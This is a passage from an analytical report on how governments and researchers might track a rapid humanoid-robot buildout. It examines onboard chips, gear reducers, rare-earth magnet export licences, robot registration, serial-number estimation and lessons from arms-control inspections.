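These efforts concern chips in data centres, but a robot may do most of its computing on a chip it carries. Nvidia makes small computers for robots under the name Jetson. The research version of Unitree's G1 humanoid carries a Jetson Orin, and Nvidia launched a much faster model, Jetson Thor, in August 2025. By Nvidia's specifications, Thor can perform 517 trillion 8-bit operations a second, against 1,979 trillion for an H100. A million robots with one Thor each would therefore have about as much computing power as 260,000 H100s. With the Orin model that Unitree uses, the figure would be nearer 25,000.

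The methods for tracing data-centre chips would mostly miss these computers. Thor uses ordinary low-power memory and doesn't need CoWoS packaging, so a robot buildout might not show up in two of the three component records. Thor computers cost only about $3,000 each in bulk at launch, and a box of them would be hard to distinguish from other electronics at a border.

Robot makers differ in how much computing they leave to data centres. Figure, an American company, said in 2025 that its Helix control system ran entirely on chips inside the robot. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, from the same year, ran its main model in a data centre and a smaller part on the robot, but the company soon released a version that needs no network connection. Developers still use data centres to train such systems and to run simulations in which the systems practise tasks. That work doesn't have to grow with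 the number of robots, because a company can copy a trained model to any number of machines.

A rough calculation shows how much the design matters. Suppose a model with 7 billion parameters, about the size of the larger part of Helix, runs in a data centre. A model of this kind needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, a small piece of text or image. If it processes 500 tokens for every decision and makes ten decisions a second, each robot needs

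2 × 7 billion × 500 × 10 = 70 trillion operations a second

An H100 running at 30 per cent of its top speed could serve about eight robots, so a million robots would need about 120,000 H100s. If the robots controlled their own movements and received a new plan from the data centre once a minute, about 200 H100s could run the same model for all of them. A larger model would raise both figures, but the gap between them would remain.

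The world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Even if every robot needed an eighth of a chip, that would be enough for 160 million robots, about 10,000 times the number of humanoids made that year. A count of data-centre chips is therefore almost useless as an upper limit on the size of a robot fleet. It can't provide a lower limit either, since 200 chips, or even 120,000, could go to robots without noticeably changing the total.

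H100-equivalents measure only how fast a chip can calculate, but serving many robots or AI agents at once also depends on its memory. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch's research, says that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak calculating speed grew 2.6-fold. The larger figure comes from a model of the hardware, and a test with one AI system reached only about half the predicted output. So even when the stock of chips is known, the number of robots it can serve is uncertain.

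Chip counts are more informative about the AI systems that would design factories, place orders and manage construction. If those systems need the largest models, they will probably run in big data centres for some time. A shortage of chips could then slow an industrial explosion, and a sudden rise in computing might be an early warning of one. But the chips could equally be used to write software or answer questions.

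Cheaper chips would weaken even that link. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing as Nvidia in 2026, partly because China is short of high-bandwidth memory. This shortfall is a severe handicap for training the most advanced AI, but a much smaller one for running robots. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had already produced about 900,000 H100-equivalents. If the chips perform as advertised, they could serve more than seven million robots on the heavier assumption above.

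Those chips came from ten designers, and ChinaTalk left out several smaller designers that publish no specifications. If robots could use chips made by older methods, many more factories could supply them, and those factories also make chips for cars, phones and cameras. Inspectors who watched only the most advanced plants would then miss much of the supply, and a robot maker could buy its chips without appearing in any of the records that make AI chips easy to trace.

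## Tracing motors, gears, magnets and finished robots

Most of a humanoid robot's parts are ordinary. Phones, cars and household appliances already use so many cameras, batteries, bearings and wires that a million extra robots a year would barely affect world demand for them. The unusual parts are in the actuators, which move the joints. An actuator usually combines a motor, sensors and a reducer, a precision gear that turns the motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers.

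### Which parts would stand out

Denain and Rivière listed the parts of a fairly simple humanoid and compared the list with world production of each part. The table uses their figures to show what share of each part's current world output a million humanoids a year would need.

| Part | What it does | Share of present world output |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducer | Drives load-bearing joints such as the thighs | 200% |
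| Cycloidal reducer | Drives elbows and similar joints | 200% |
| Strain wave reducer | Fits into wrists and other tight spaces | 100% |
| Torque sensor | Measures the twisting force at a joint | 80% |
| High-resolution encoder | Measures a joint's angle | 80% |
| Planetary roller screw | Turns rotation into a strong, straight push | 67% |
| Motion controller | Coordinates the motors | 27% |
| Servo motor | Powers a joint | 22% |
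| Camera | Supplies images to the control system | Under 0.1% |

In the top two rows, each robot has six planetary and four cycloidal reducers. A million robots therefore need 6 million planetary reducers, when the world makes about 3 million a year, and 4 million cycloidal reducers, when it makes about 2 million. Denain and Rivière think they have probably underestimated world output of sensors, screws and motors because manufacturers publish little, so the true shares for those parts may be lower.

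Reducers are a good early signal of growth in humanoid robot production. A million humanoids would need more reducers than the world currently supplies, so reducer makers would have to add production lines before the robots could be built. Two of the main suppliers, Harmonic Drive Systems and Nabtesco, are listed Japanese companies that report their results every quarter. Cameras are a weaker signal because robot makers could buy enough for a million humanoids without anyone noticing.

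Rising reducer sales don't necessarily mean that more humanoids are being built, because factories also buy about 570,000 robotic arms a year, and a typical arm has about six joints. A 20 per cent rise in arm sales would require nearly 700,000 more reducers, enough for about 30,000 humanoids of this design. The number of reducers per humanoid also varies by design. Tesla's current Optimus humanoid has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think that hands this complex could at least triple the number of reducers per robot. An estimate of the number of robots based only on the number of reducers could be wrong by the same factor.

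The signal will also weaken as supply grows. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and they think a surge in demand could multiply it by 10 to 30. A million humanoids would take half of a quadrupled supply of planetary reducers, but only 7 to 20 per cent of the supply after a surge. An extra 100,000 robots would then take at most 2 per cent, well within the normal variation of a fast-growing business. Reducers are therefore most useful for detecting the first big expansion.

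### From magnets back to the mine

The motors need strong magnets, usually made from neodymium, iron and boron. Manufacturers often add a little dysprosium or terbium, two scarcer rare-earth metals, so the magnets keep their strength when hot. According to Fortune, Elon Musk said in 2025 that the motors in Optimus's arms needed such magnets because they had to work in a small space without overheating.

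The magnets used in robots wouldn't stand out by weight in world production. If each robot used 3 kilograms, which is only a rough assumption, a million robots would need 3,000 tonnes, about 1 per cent of the roughly 300,000 tonnes of these magnets made each year. They are easier to trace than that suggests because China dominates the supply chain and requires a lot of paperwork. China mined 60 per cent of the rare earths used in magnets in 2024 and refined 91 per cent, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). Its share of magnet production is higher still.

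Since June 2025, Chinese companies have had to enter their rare-earth transactions, including volumes and customers' names, in a national database. *Rare Earth Product Traceability System Mandated from June 1* (2025), by the Chinese metals information company SMM, says the system covers mining, refining, processing, domestic trade, imports and exports. *China increases scrutiny over rare earth magnets with new tracking system* cites people familiar with the system who say magnet producers have to report too.

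With those records, Chinese officials could do material accounting for magnets much as Epoch AI does for chips. Suppose a motor company bought 300 tonnes of magnets and reported making enough motors for 50,000 robots. At 3 kilograms of magnets per robot, those motors would use 150 tonnes. The other half might be in a warehouse or in motors for electric bicycles, but officials would know which company to ask. Foreign governments and researchers can't see the database.

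### What buyers have to disclose

China also collects information about factories abroad. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence to export seven rare-earth elements, including dysprosium and terbium, as well as their alloys and compounds and some magnets. The Chinese supplier must apply for the licence but depends on the foreign customer to explain what the material is for, as Zhou (2026) notes in a briefing for the law firm Taylor Wessing.

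CISTEC, a Japanese trade-control organisation, translated the commerce ministry's guide to these applications in *中国両用品目輸出許可申請表作成ガイドラインの公表等について* (2025). Applicants have to send the contract, a technical description of the goods, a certificate signed by the company that will use them, and a profile of that company covering its assets, number of employees and main products. They can add photographs of its production site. To justify the quantity, they can refer to the user's production capacity and its customers' demand. They also have to describe the use specifically, and the guide gives the example of making fire-resistant bricks from graphite.

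Some companies have had to disclose more than that. Johnson and Triolo, in *Navigating China’s Rare Earth Export Controls*, describe requests for chemical compositions, processing methods and customers' names. B&C Speakers, an Italian maker of concert loudspeakers, sent pictures and a video of its production line, and its supply chain director said officials would otherwise have put the application aside (*Financial Times*, reprinted in Vietnam Agriculture, 2025). In the first weeks of the scheme, companies also had to apply separately for each magnet formula, according to SMM.

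If a foreign robot company made its own motors, an application like this would almost be a declaration of its production capacity. The ministry would know how many people worked there, what the production line looked like, how much the company said it could make and how many tonnes of magnets it received. At 3 kilograms per robot, 30 tonnes would be enough for 10,000 robots. If the company applied for that much but its workshop could build only 1,000 robots, an official would have good reason to ask what the other 27 tonnes were for.

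The answers are probably more reliable as a list of companies than as a measure of output. A buyer that fears a shortage has a reason to exaggerate its capacity so it can stockpile. Also, the ministry's purpose is to control exports, and outsiders don't know whether it ever totals the answers.

The largest gap is that finished motors don't need a licence. SMM's *China Issues FAQs Clarifying Control Scope of Rare Earth Dual-Use Items* (2025) reports that the ministry's guidance covers simple magnet products such as rings but exempts motors and loudspeakers. A table of the controls by the law firm Pillsbury lists the same exemption. A robot maker in Ohio that buys complete actuators from China therefore doesn't have to submit a photograph of its factory. Exempt products haven't always been simple to export, because Chinese customs checks had spread beyond magnets by the summer of 2025, according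 to CISTEC (2025).

European officials can see part of the same trade. The European Commission's *Monitoring tool for licences application on goods targeted by export restrictions* (2025) describes a platform where companies can record their requests for Chinese export licences and any customs problems. The Commission built the platform to help companies get their licences, but officials could also use it to see which European firms were suddenly asking for more magnets, if those firms reported their requests.

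### The controls in late 2026

The April 2025 licensing rules still apply. News reports about a "pause" refer to a much wider set of controls that China announced in October 2025 and suspended a month later. China Briefing's *How Will China's Rare Earth Export Controls Impact Industries and Businesses?* (2025) noted that the suspension left the April rules in place. On 9 November 2026 China extended the suspension until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*.

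One of the suspended measures, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) from China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM), would require licences for some sales of rare-earth products between companies outside China. If the notice came into force, the ministry would start to receive information about these sales.

China has separately paused its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The pause runs until 27 January 2027, but China's general licensing rules for those minerals still apply, as an analyst explains in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

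Some companies can't get the materials at all. In June 2026 the ministry said it would deny permits to ten American companies, according to Sadden (2026). S&P Global's *China bans rare earth exports to 14 European companies* (2026) reports similar action the following month. A company that can't get a licence has no reason to keep sending the ministry information about its factory, so a ban reduces what the ministry can learn. China can still learn of evasion from informants, who since 1 July have been able to earn rewards for reporting breaches of the controls on strategic minerals, according to the consultancy Adamas Intelligence.

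### What customs codes miss

Ordinary trade statistics are public but much less specific. Most countries classify goods with the same six-digit codes, and the code for gears also covers gearboxes for conveyor belts and screws for machine tools. A motor with a gearbox attached counts as a motor, so if a robot maker switched from buying separate reducers to complete actuators, its reducers would disappear from the gear statistics. China's 2026 tariff schedule has a separate line for "intelligent bionic robots", which may help count finished humanoids but not their parts.

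Chinese exporters of controlled minerals have similar trouble with codes. The ministry's guide says some controlled goods have no matching customs code in its catalogue, so the exporter has to enter one. CISTEC's *中国商務部による希土類関連品目等の両用品目に関するQAについて* (2025) warns that the ministry's later answers about products containing controlled minerals sometimes differ from its earlier ones.

Price changes cause a different error. Chinese reducer makers have been accepting lower profits to win business from Japanese rivals. If the price of a reducer halved while the number traded doubled, the value of the trade wouldn't change. Weight is a better guide where customs offices publish it, although it still doesn't separate robot gears from other gears.

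Comparing two countries' trade records can reveal missing shipments, as it may have done for AI servers sent from Malaysia to China. Robot parts would produce more mismatches with harmless explanations, because one country might record an actuator as a motor and the other as a machine part. The importer's total should also be slightly higher than the exporter's, because import values usually include freight and insurance and export values don't. Rapid growth has the opposite effect. If trade doubles every year and goods spend six weeks at sea, the importer's total for the year will be about 8 per cent below the exporter's even when every shipment arrives.

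Customs records don't cover parts that stay in one country. Most humanoids come from China, where gear makers, robot makers and customers are often in the same industrial districts. Trade statistics would be more useful for tracking a buildout in a country that had to import its reducers.

### Machine tools that lock when someone moves them

A company that wants to make its own reducers needs machines that can cut and grind gears to within a few thousandths of a millimetre, but it might not need many. A grinding machine that finishes a gear every three minutes and runs for 6,000 hours a year would finish 120,000 gears a year. A million humanoids, each with six planetary reducers of about five gears, would need about 30 million gears, or a year's work from about 250 machines. Making the humanoids' other types of reducer would require additional machines.

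It should be possible to trace a few hundred expensive machines, since the manufacturers know their customers and often service the machines for years. But car makers already own many gear-grinding machines, and some may become available without a new order because electric cars need fewer gears than petrol cars. Some of these machines might not be accurate enough for robot joints.

Some machine-tool makers, notably in Japan, can also tell when a customer has moved a machine. They fit relocation detectors because a machine that cuts aircraft parts can also cut parts for missiles or uranium centrifuges, and a buyer might pass it to someone who couldn't get an export licence. If the sensor detects a move, the control system locks the machine. The owner then has to contact the maker, which checks the new location and user before unlocking it.

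The maker's list of where its machines are would be the useful part of this system for tracking a buildout. A government could ask several makers for their lists and look for places where gear-grinding machines were accumulating. The detector adds information only when a machine moves. It doesn't register what the machine makes, so a factory could switch from truck gears to robot gears without setting it off. Older machines and many cheaper ones have no detector, and a skilled technician might get around the lock by replacing the control system.

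### Counting by serial number

A different method starts from finished products. During the Second World War, German manufacturers numbered their tanks and many of the parts. Allied soldiers captured some of them, and analysts used the numbers to estimate how many tanks Germany was making. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, a 1947 paper by the economists Richard Ruggles and Henry Brodie, describes how they did this.

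Statisticians now call the simplest version of this the German tank problem. Suppose a factory numbers its products 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an observer sees a random sample of *k* of them. If *m* is the highest number in the sample, the best estimate of the total is

*N* ≈ *m* + *m*/*k* − 1

The highest number seen is almost certainly below the true total, so the formula adds a correction. The correction equals the average gap between the numbers in the sample, because the gap above the highest number is likely to be about as large as the gaps below it.

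Suppose people post photographs of five robots of the same model, and the highest serial number is 4,600. The estimate is

4,600 + 4,600/5 − 1 = 5,519

Five robots give only a rough estimate. If the factory had made more than about 8,400, there would be less than a 5 per cent chance that all five numbers would be 4,600 or lower. With 50 photographs and the same highest number, the estimate would be 4,691 and the 5 per cent limit would fall to about 4,900.

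The wartime analysts could compare their results with German records after the war:

| Tanks made in | Estimate from serial numbers | Earlier intelligence estimate | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

The serial-number estimate was 39 per cent too high for June 1940 but within 10 per cent for the other two months. Conventional intelligence estimates were four and a half to eight times the actual figures.

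The analysts' work was harder than just applying the formula. Gearbox numbers ran in unbroken sequences, but chassis and engine numbers were more complicated. For one estimate, analysts examined the wheels of just two tanks. Marks on the wheels showed how many moulds the factories were using, and British wheel makers advised on how many wheels a mould could produce in a month. From this, the analysts estimated that 270 tanks were made in February 1944, close to the 276 in German records.

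A modern example is the tracker Bloomberg launched in 2018 to estimate production of Tesla's Model 3. Every car has a 17-character identification number that ends in a serial number. Bloomberg collected the identification numbers that Tesla registered with the American road-safety regulator and those that owners reported or posted online. Tesla registered numbers in batches before it built the cars, so the registrations alone could make production look too high. Bloomberg could check its estimates against the totals Tesla published every quarter.

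Shipment figures leave out robots that a manufacturer keeps for its own factories, but serial numbers could help observers estimate total production. Suppose a company makes 10,000 robots, numbers them in one sequence, keeps 4,000 and sells the rest. If it chooses which ones to keep roughly at random, the robots it sells will carry numbers from across the whole range. An observer who saw only those robots would still estimate the total at close to 10,000. The method fails if the company numbers the robots it keeps in a separate sequence.

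Estimating monthly output is harder than estimating the total. In the example with 50 photographs, the typical error is about 90 robots. A second estimate made a month later from new photographs would have a similar error, and the difference between the two totals would typically be off by about 130. That would be tolerable if the factory made 2,000 robots a month but not if it made 400. The estimates also lag production, because the photographs show robots that have already reached customers. If the lag is three months and the cumulative total doubles every year, the estimated total will be about 16 per cent too low.

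A company can easily prevent outsiders from using serial numbers to count its products. Apple began using random serial numbers in 2021, and a robot maker could do the same. It might only want to hide its sales from competitors, not conceal a buildout.

### Registering every robot

A government can make companies register their robots instead of estimating how many there are. Xinhua reports that China's scheme for humanoids uses a 29-digit code, with 4 digits for the company, 6 for the model and 17 for the individual machine. If companies number their machines in order, outsiders could use photographs of the codes to estimate the number of robots and check the register independently. They would need a separate estimate for each model, and the first 28,000 or so registered robots already covered 200 models.

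The rules also apply after a robot is sold. 周 (2026) reports in *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理* that a repairer who replaces a key part needs authorisation, must link the code to the robot again and must retest the robot. An owner must cancel the links to a robot's code before recycling the robot. If companies comply, the register can therefore show how many humanoids are in use as well as how many have been made. Unitree has connected all its machines to the platform, and more than 30 leading companies have agreed to help extend the scheme.

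The authorities may eventually learn how much the robots are used. NewsGhana's *China Launches Digital ID System for All Humanoid Robots* says that each code connects to live data on joint wear, battery health and use. This would be very valuable for measuring a buildout, since a robot that runs for 20 hours a day does far more work than one in a showroom. However, the two Chinese state-media reports don't describe live monitoring on this scale, and a system that can store such data may not receive it from every robot.

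It is also unclear which robots the scheme covers. NewsGhana says it applies to every two-legged robot made in China, while 周 says the filing rule applies to humanoids sold or used there. Under the narrower rule, exported robots might be missing.

No other country appears to have a comparable register for humanoids. A register that gave each factory one number would not show how many robots there were. American drone registration has this problem with hobby pilots, who register once and put the same number on all of their drones, so the total for that group is the number of pilots, not aircraft.

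### When the industry supplies itself

Robots are harder to track through their parts when companies stop buying the parts. Unitree says it designs its own motors and reducers, and Tesla designs actuators for Optimus. A fast buildout would encourage more companies to make their own parts, because a robot maker that can't get enough reducers has a strong reason to produce them itself.

Suppose a company doubles its production every year while halving the share of planetary reducers that it buys:

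| Year | Robots made | Share of reducers bought | Reducers bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100% | 600,000 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 50% | 600,000 |
| 3 | 400,000 | 25% | 600,000 |

An observer who saw only the purchases would conclude that the company wasn't growing. The objection is correct about reducers, which are among the easier parts to make in-house. Denain and Rivière point out that making them doesn't require a clean room, and that their tolerances are measured in micrometres, while those for chips are measured in nanometres.

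Reducer makers buy steel and grinding machines, and motor makers buy magnets and copper wire. Each step back along the supply chain leads to inputs with more uses. A reducer of the right size probably goes into a robot, but the grinding machine that made it could also make truck gears, and the steel could go into almost anything.

A company would probably bring final assembly and actuators in-house first, followed by gears and ordinary motors. Precision machine tools should take longer. Magnets are harder for a company outside China, because it also needs refined rare earths. Triolo notes that after China's brief export restrictions of 2010 and 2011, the market took nearly two years to return to normal, and he expects the present adjustment to take years as well. A buildout in America or Europe would therefore probably depend on Chinese magnets or motors for some time. If production doubled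 every year, it would grow eightfold during three years of dependence.

A company could also avoid being traced through rare-earth magnets by using motors that don't need them. These motors are usually bigger or heavier for the same strength, which matters more in a robot's wrist than in a factory fan.

Advanced chips would probably have to come from outside suppliers for longer than any other manufactured part, although robots might be able to run on older chips. Raw materials would have to come from outside for even longer, because a factory can't choose where copper ore is found.

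What counts as external also depends on where the observer is. A Chinese robot maker can buy almost everything within China, so a foreign government tracking trade across China's border might see only imports of ore, some advanced chips and a few precision machine tools. If one owner controlled the mine, the refinery and the factory, there might be no sales between them to record. The materials would still have to be transported, but the materials in a million humanoids a year would fill only about eight 25-tonne lorries a day.

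## What inspections of factories have achieved, and the access they need

When one company owns the mine, the refinery and the robot factory, outsiders may find few sales or shipments to follow. The surest way to learn what the factory makes is then to inspect it. For decades, governments have let foreign inspectors into missile plants, chemical works and nuclear sites. These inspectors have checked known sites well but have missed most of the secret ones.

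### Thirty people at the gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each government declared the location, number and dimensions of its missiles, and the other's inspectors visited the declared sites to count and measure the missiles. Under the INF Treaty and the later START I and New START treaties, each side could make between 10 and 28 visits a year. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews the INF Treaty and the other main nuclear agreements.

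Occasional visits weren't enough to check missile production. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and went on assembling the permitted SS-25, which had a very similar-looking first stage. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* how 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a Hercules plant in Utah.

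The inspectors stayed outside the factories. A fence with sensors or cameras surrounded each site, and anything big enough to hold a banned missile could leave only through a few gates, with advance notice. At the gates, the inspectors measured or weighed it and, if necessary, X-rayed it. The two countries used this method at only three plants in all.

Baker found just one allegation of serious secret cheating under the three treaties. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of developing and testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. The INF Treaty's gate inspections had ended in 2001, and American inspectors had stayed at Votkinsk under START I only until 2009. The United States seems to have relied mainly on satellites and other intelligence. The case is therefore poor evidence for or against gate monitoring.

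Gate monitoring would partly suit a robot factory, because a plant that makes 10,000 robots a year ships only about 27 a day, which a few people could easily count. But at 30 inspectors each, a hundred such plants would need 3,000 inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the worldwide ban, has about 100 inspectors. Automatic counters could replace many of the people, but they couldn't count robots that stay inside to help build the next ones. New START dropped gate monitoring, reportedly because it had been expensive and not very useful.

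### Chemical plants that make ordinary goods

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer precedent for robot factories because it covers thousands of commercial plants with legal products. It lists dangerous chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 consists mostly of weapons such as sarin, which states may make only in tiny amounts for purposes such as research. The convention's rules for commercial plants depend on what they make:

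| Type of plant | Example of a product | Routine inspections apply above | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 10 tonnes a year for most chemicals | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics and once used as a poison gas | 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | Formaldehyde | 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |

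Governments declare these plants every year. Inspectors tour a plant, check its records and may take samples, mainly to confirm that it isn't making Schedule 1 chemicals. The company can cover or withhold things that would reveal trade secrets.

Roughly 5,000 industrial sites are open to routine inspection, and before the pandemic the OPCW carried out about 240 industry inspections a year. At that rate, inspectors would visit the average site about once every 20 years. If one site were cheating and the OPCW chose sites at random, inspectors would have about a 40 per cent chance of visiting it within a decade. The OPCW visits Schedule 2 sites more often, so it visits most of the others less often than once every 20 years.

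The declarations would be of little use for measuring growth. Makers of ordinary organic chemicals report only whether their output is under 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes or more than 10,000 tonnes, so a plant could expand almost tenfold and still report the same range. These ranges are good enough for choosing which sites to visit, but declarations for robot factories would need to give actual figures.

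The best-known failures involved governments' weapons programmes rather than commercial plants. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared a chemical arsenal, but investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW later concluded that its forces had released sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 undeclared sites might have been involved in the programme. In 2018, months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed everything it had declared, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that Britain traced to Russia. The convention had always banned Novichok agents as weapons, but its schedules didn't include them until 2020.

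### Nuclear inspections before and after Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't use civilian nuclear material to make them. Under the original agreements, governments declare their nuclear facilities, except mines, mills and some waste sites, and report how much material each one holds. Inspectors count and weigh containers, take samples, compare buildings with their floor plans and install seals and cameras. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for at least a 90 per cent chance of noticing if enough for one bomb goes missing.

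According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Its verification budget for 2022 was about $150 million. No country is known to have removed enough material for a bomb from a declared facility under these agreements.

Inspections were less successful at finding secret nuclear work. By the count Baker uses, seven countries pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the original agreements, inspectors missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea. In the seventh country, North Korea, inspectors found on their first inspections that the government had processed more plutonium than it had declared.

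Iraq's nuclear programme did the most to change the inspection system. Some of the secret work took place in buildings next to ones the IAEA was inspecting, and outsiders discovered how far it had got only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The negotiators of the original inspection agreements had assumed that intelligence agencies would find secret plants, and that most countries couldn't build a complete nuclear industry alone. They also thought governments would refuse wider access.

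Governments then negotiated the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that more than half of the treaty's non-nuclear states have since adopted. It requires those states to declare related activities such as building centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It also lets inspectors request access to almost any location and wipe surfaces there for traces of nuclear material. A robot factory leaves no such traces, so inspectors who arrived after the machines had gone might find only an empty hall.

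Even with these powers, the IAEA needs someone to tell it where to look. It has investigated secret facilities in four countries. In Syria, North Korea and Iran it acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had exceptional powers after the war. *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology* (Pabian, 2015) notes that the agency has also had its own satellite imagery unit since 2001. The paper's examples of mistakes by image analysts include a suspected centrifuge plant in Syria that was really a cotton mill, and a suspected reactor in Iran that was a round hotel under construction. A search for robot factories would raise many such questions, and a visit can settle them in an afternoon.

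### How much a clean record proves

Baker concludes that the strongest verification system of each main type has had "zero known major failures", meaning that it detected every publicly known attempt at a serious violation. He applies this standard to nuclear inspections under the Additional Protocol, the INF and START treaties, and the worldwide sensor network used to detect nuclear tests.

There have been very few known attempts at violation by which to judge these systems. Baker calls the Additional Protocol "nearly untested" against secret weapons programmes, because Iran's is the only known case. A system that caught only half of all violations would still have a 50% chance of a perfect record after one attempt. The sensor network has done better, detecting all six of North Korea's known tests, although North Korea announced them. A system with a 50% chance of detecting each test would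 detect all six only once in 64 tries.

An undiscovered violation wouldn't count against the record either. Baker replies that nuclear secrets tend to come out. Governments want credit for a new weapon, and a change of leadership or policy can expose an old programme, as happened in South Africa and Libya. This argument is weaker for robot factories, because a company that makes its own robots may never have a reason to announce how many it has.

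The bigger limitation is that Baker's conclusion applies only to the strongest systems, and he points out that all of them grew out of weaker ones. The first inspections of robot factories would probably resemble the IAEA's before 1991, with reliable checks at declared plants and almost no ability to find undeclared ones.

Finally, Baker's test covers detection but not how governments respond. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement. If that's right, a system could pass the test without stopping violations.

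### Counting ordinary goods

Most of these inspectors were looking for something forbidden, so finding one hidden missile would have proved cheating. A robot buildout consists of legal goods, so finding one robot would prove nothing, and inspectors would need to estimate a total. That is harder in some ways and easier in others.

The sheer number of robots isn't the main difficulty. Baker gives a formula for the number of items that inspectors have to examine, *n*, to have a probability *p* of finding at least one that breaks the rules:

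*n* = log(1 − *p*) ÷ log(1 − share of items that break the rules)

If 1 per cent of the robots at the inspected sites were missing from a national register, inspectors would need to examine about 230 robots, chosen at random, for a 90 per cent chance of finding an unregistered one. The sample size is the same whether the sites hold 100,000 robots or 10 million. Estimating the unregistered share takes a somewhat larger sample. If the true share were 5 per cent, examining 475 robots would typically give an estimate within about one percentage point of it.

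A modest inspectorate could check samples of that size, but only at sites its inspectors can enter. The samples cannot include robots at an undeclared factory, just as the IAEA's could not include Iraq's secret equipment.

Inspectors could also measure a plant's capacity much better than anyone outside. If an assembly line finishes a robot every 20 minutes, it can make 6,000 a year in 2,000 working hours or 24,000 in 8,000 hours. Inspectors could time the line in a morning. To find out how many hours it runs, they could ask for the factory's electricity bills and its records of gears received, which outsiders rarely get. A company could stage a slow day for visitors, but it would have trouble making a year of bills and delivery records match.

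Small errors also matter less in measuring growth than in verifying a missile ban, where an inspector who missed 5 per cent of the missiles would have failed. A count that missed 5 per cent of the robots every year would still give the correct growth rate.

### Why governments refuse access

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the obstacle to arms control is a conflict between transparency and security. An agreement has to give one state enough access to trust that the other is complying, but the same access may reveal weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a war.

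Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that watches for it. Without inspectors, an agreement can last only if the expected penalty for cheating is at least as large as the expected gain. Leaving out a small discount for future gains, the condition is

[*a* + *d*(1 − *a*)] × *S* ≥ *aG* − *k*

Here *a* is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and *d* is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the most the cheat could lose if the agreement collapsed, *G* is the gain from being newly armed, and *k* is the cost of trying.

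For example, if *a* is 10 per cent, *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1, the right-hand side is 4. If *d* is 20 per cent, the left-hand side is only 2.8, so cheating is worthwhile and the agreement fails. If *d* is 50 per cent, the left-hand side rises to 5.5 and the agreement can hold.

Inspections raise *d*, but they can also improve the inspecting state's prospects in a war so much that it would rather break the agreement and use its advantage. In that case, no level of access works for both sides.

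Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in three periods that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors because it thought the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France wouldn't accept limits without them. The most successful agreement of that time covered large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly agreed to limit weapons that each could monitor on its own.

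Companies also have secrets to protect. Baker notes that major uranium producers opposed inspections of uranium mining, and that governments generally seemed to worry most about inspections of the supply-chain steps where they were ahead. China makes most of the world's humanoids and refines most of its magnet metals, so it would have the most to lose from letting competitors' engineers tour its plants. Nuclear powers once eased a similar worry by accepting IAEA inspections of their own civilian reactors, and large robot producers might have to make a comparable offer.

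According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by a new leader or social unrest can make an agreement possible. Access can also end suddenly. Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency measures in 2023 (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*), and the United States and Russia have both abandoned the INF Treaty.

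### How robot factories compare with weapons

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) rates 24 military technologies on two scales that can be used to predict where inspections will be acceptable. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which affects how many unrelated secrets an inspector might see.

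Long-range missiles are easy to distinguish from civilian technology and have few uses, so they have been among the easiest weapons to control. Nuclear technology is harder to distinguish, but it is specialised enough for governments to tolerate close inspection. Arms control is hardest for technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widely used, a category Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". It includes drones and cyber weapons, and almost none of these technologies have ever come under an arms control agreement.

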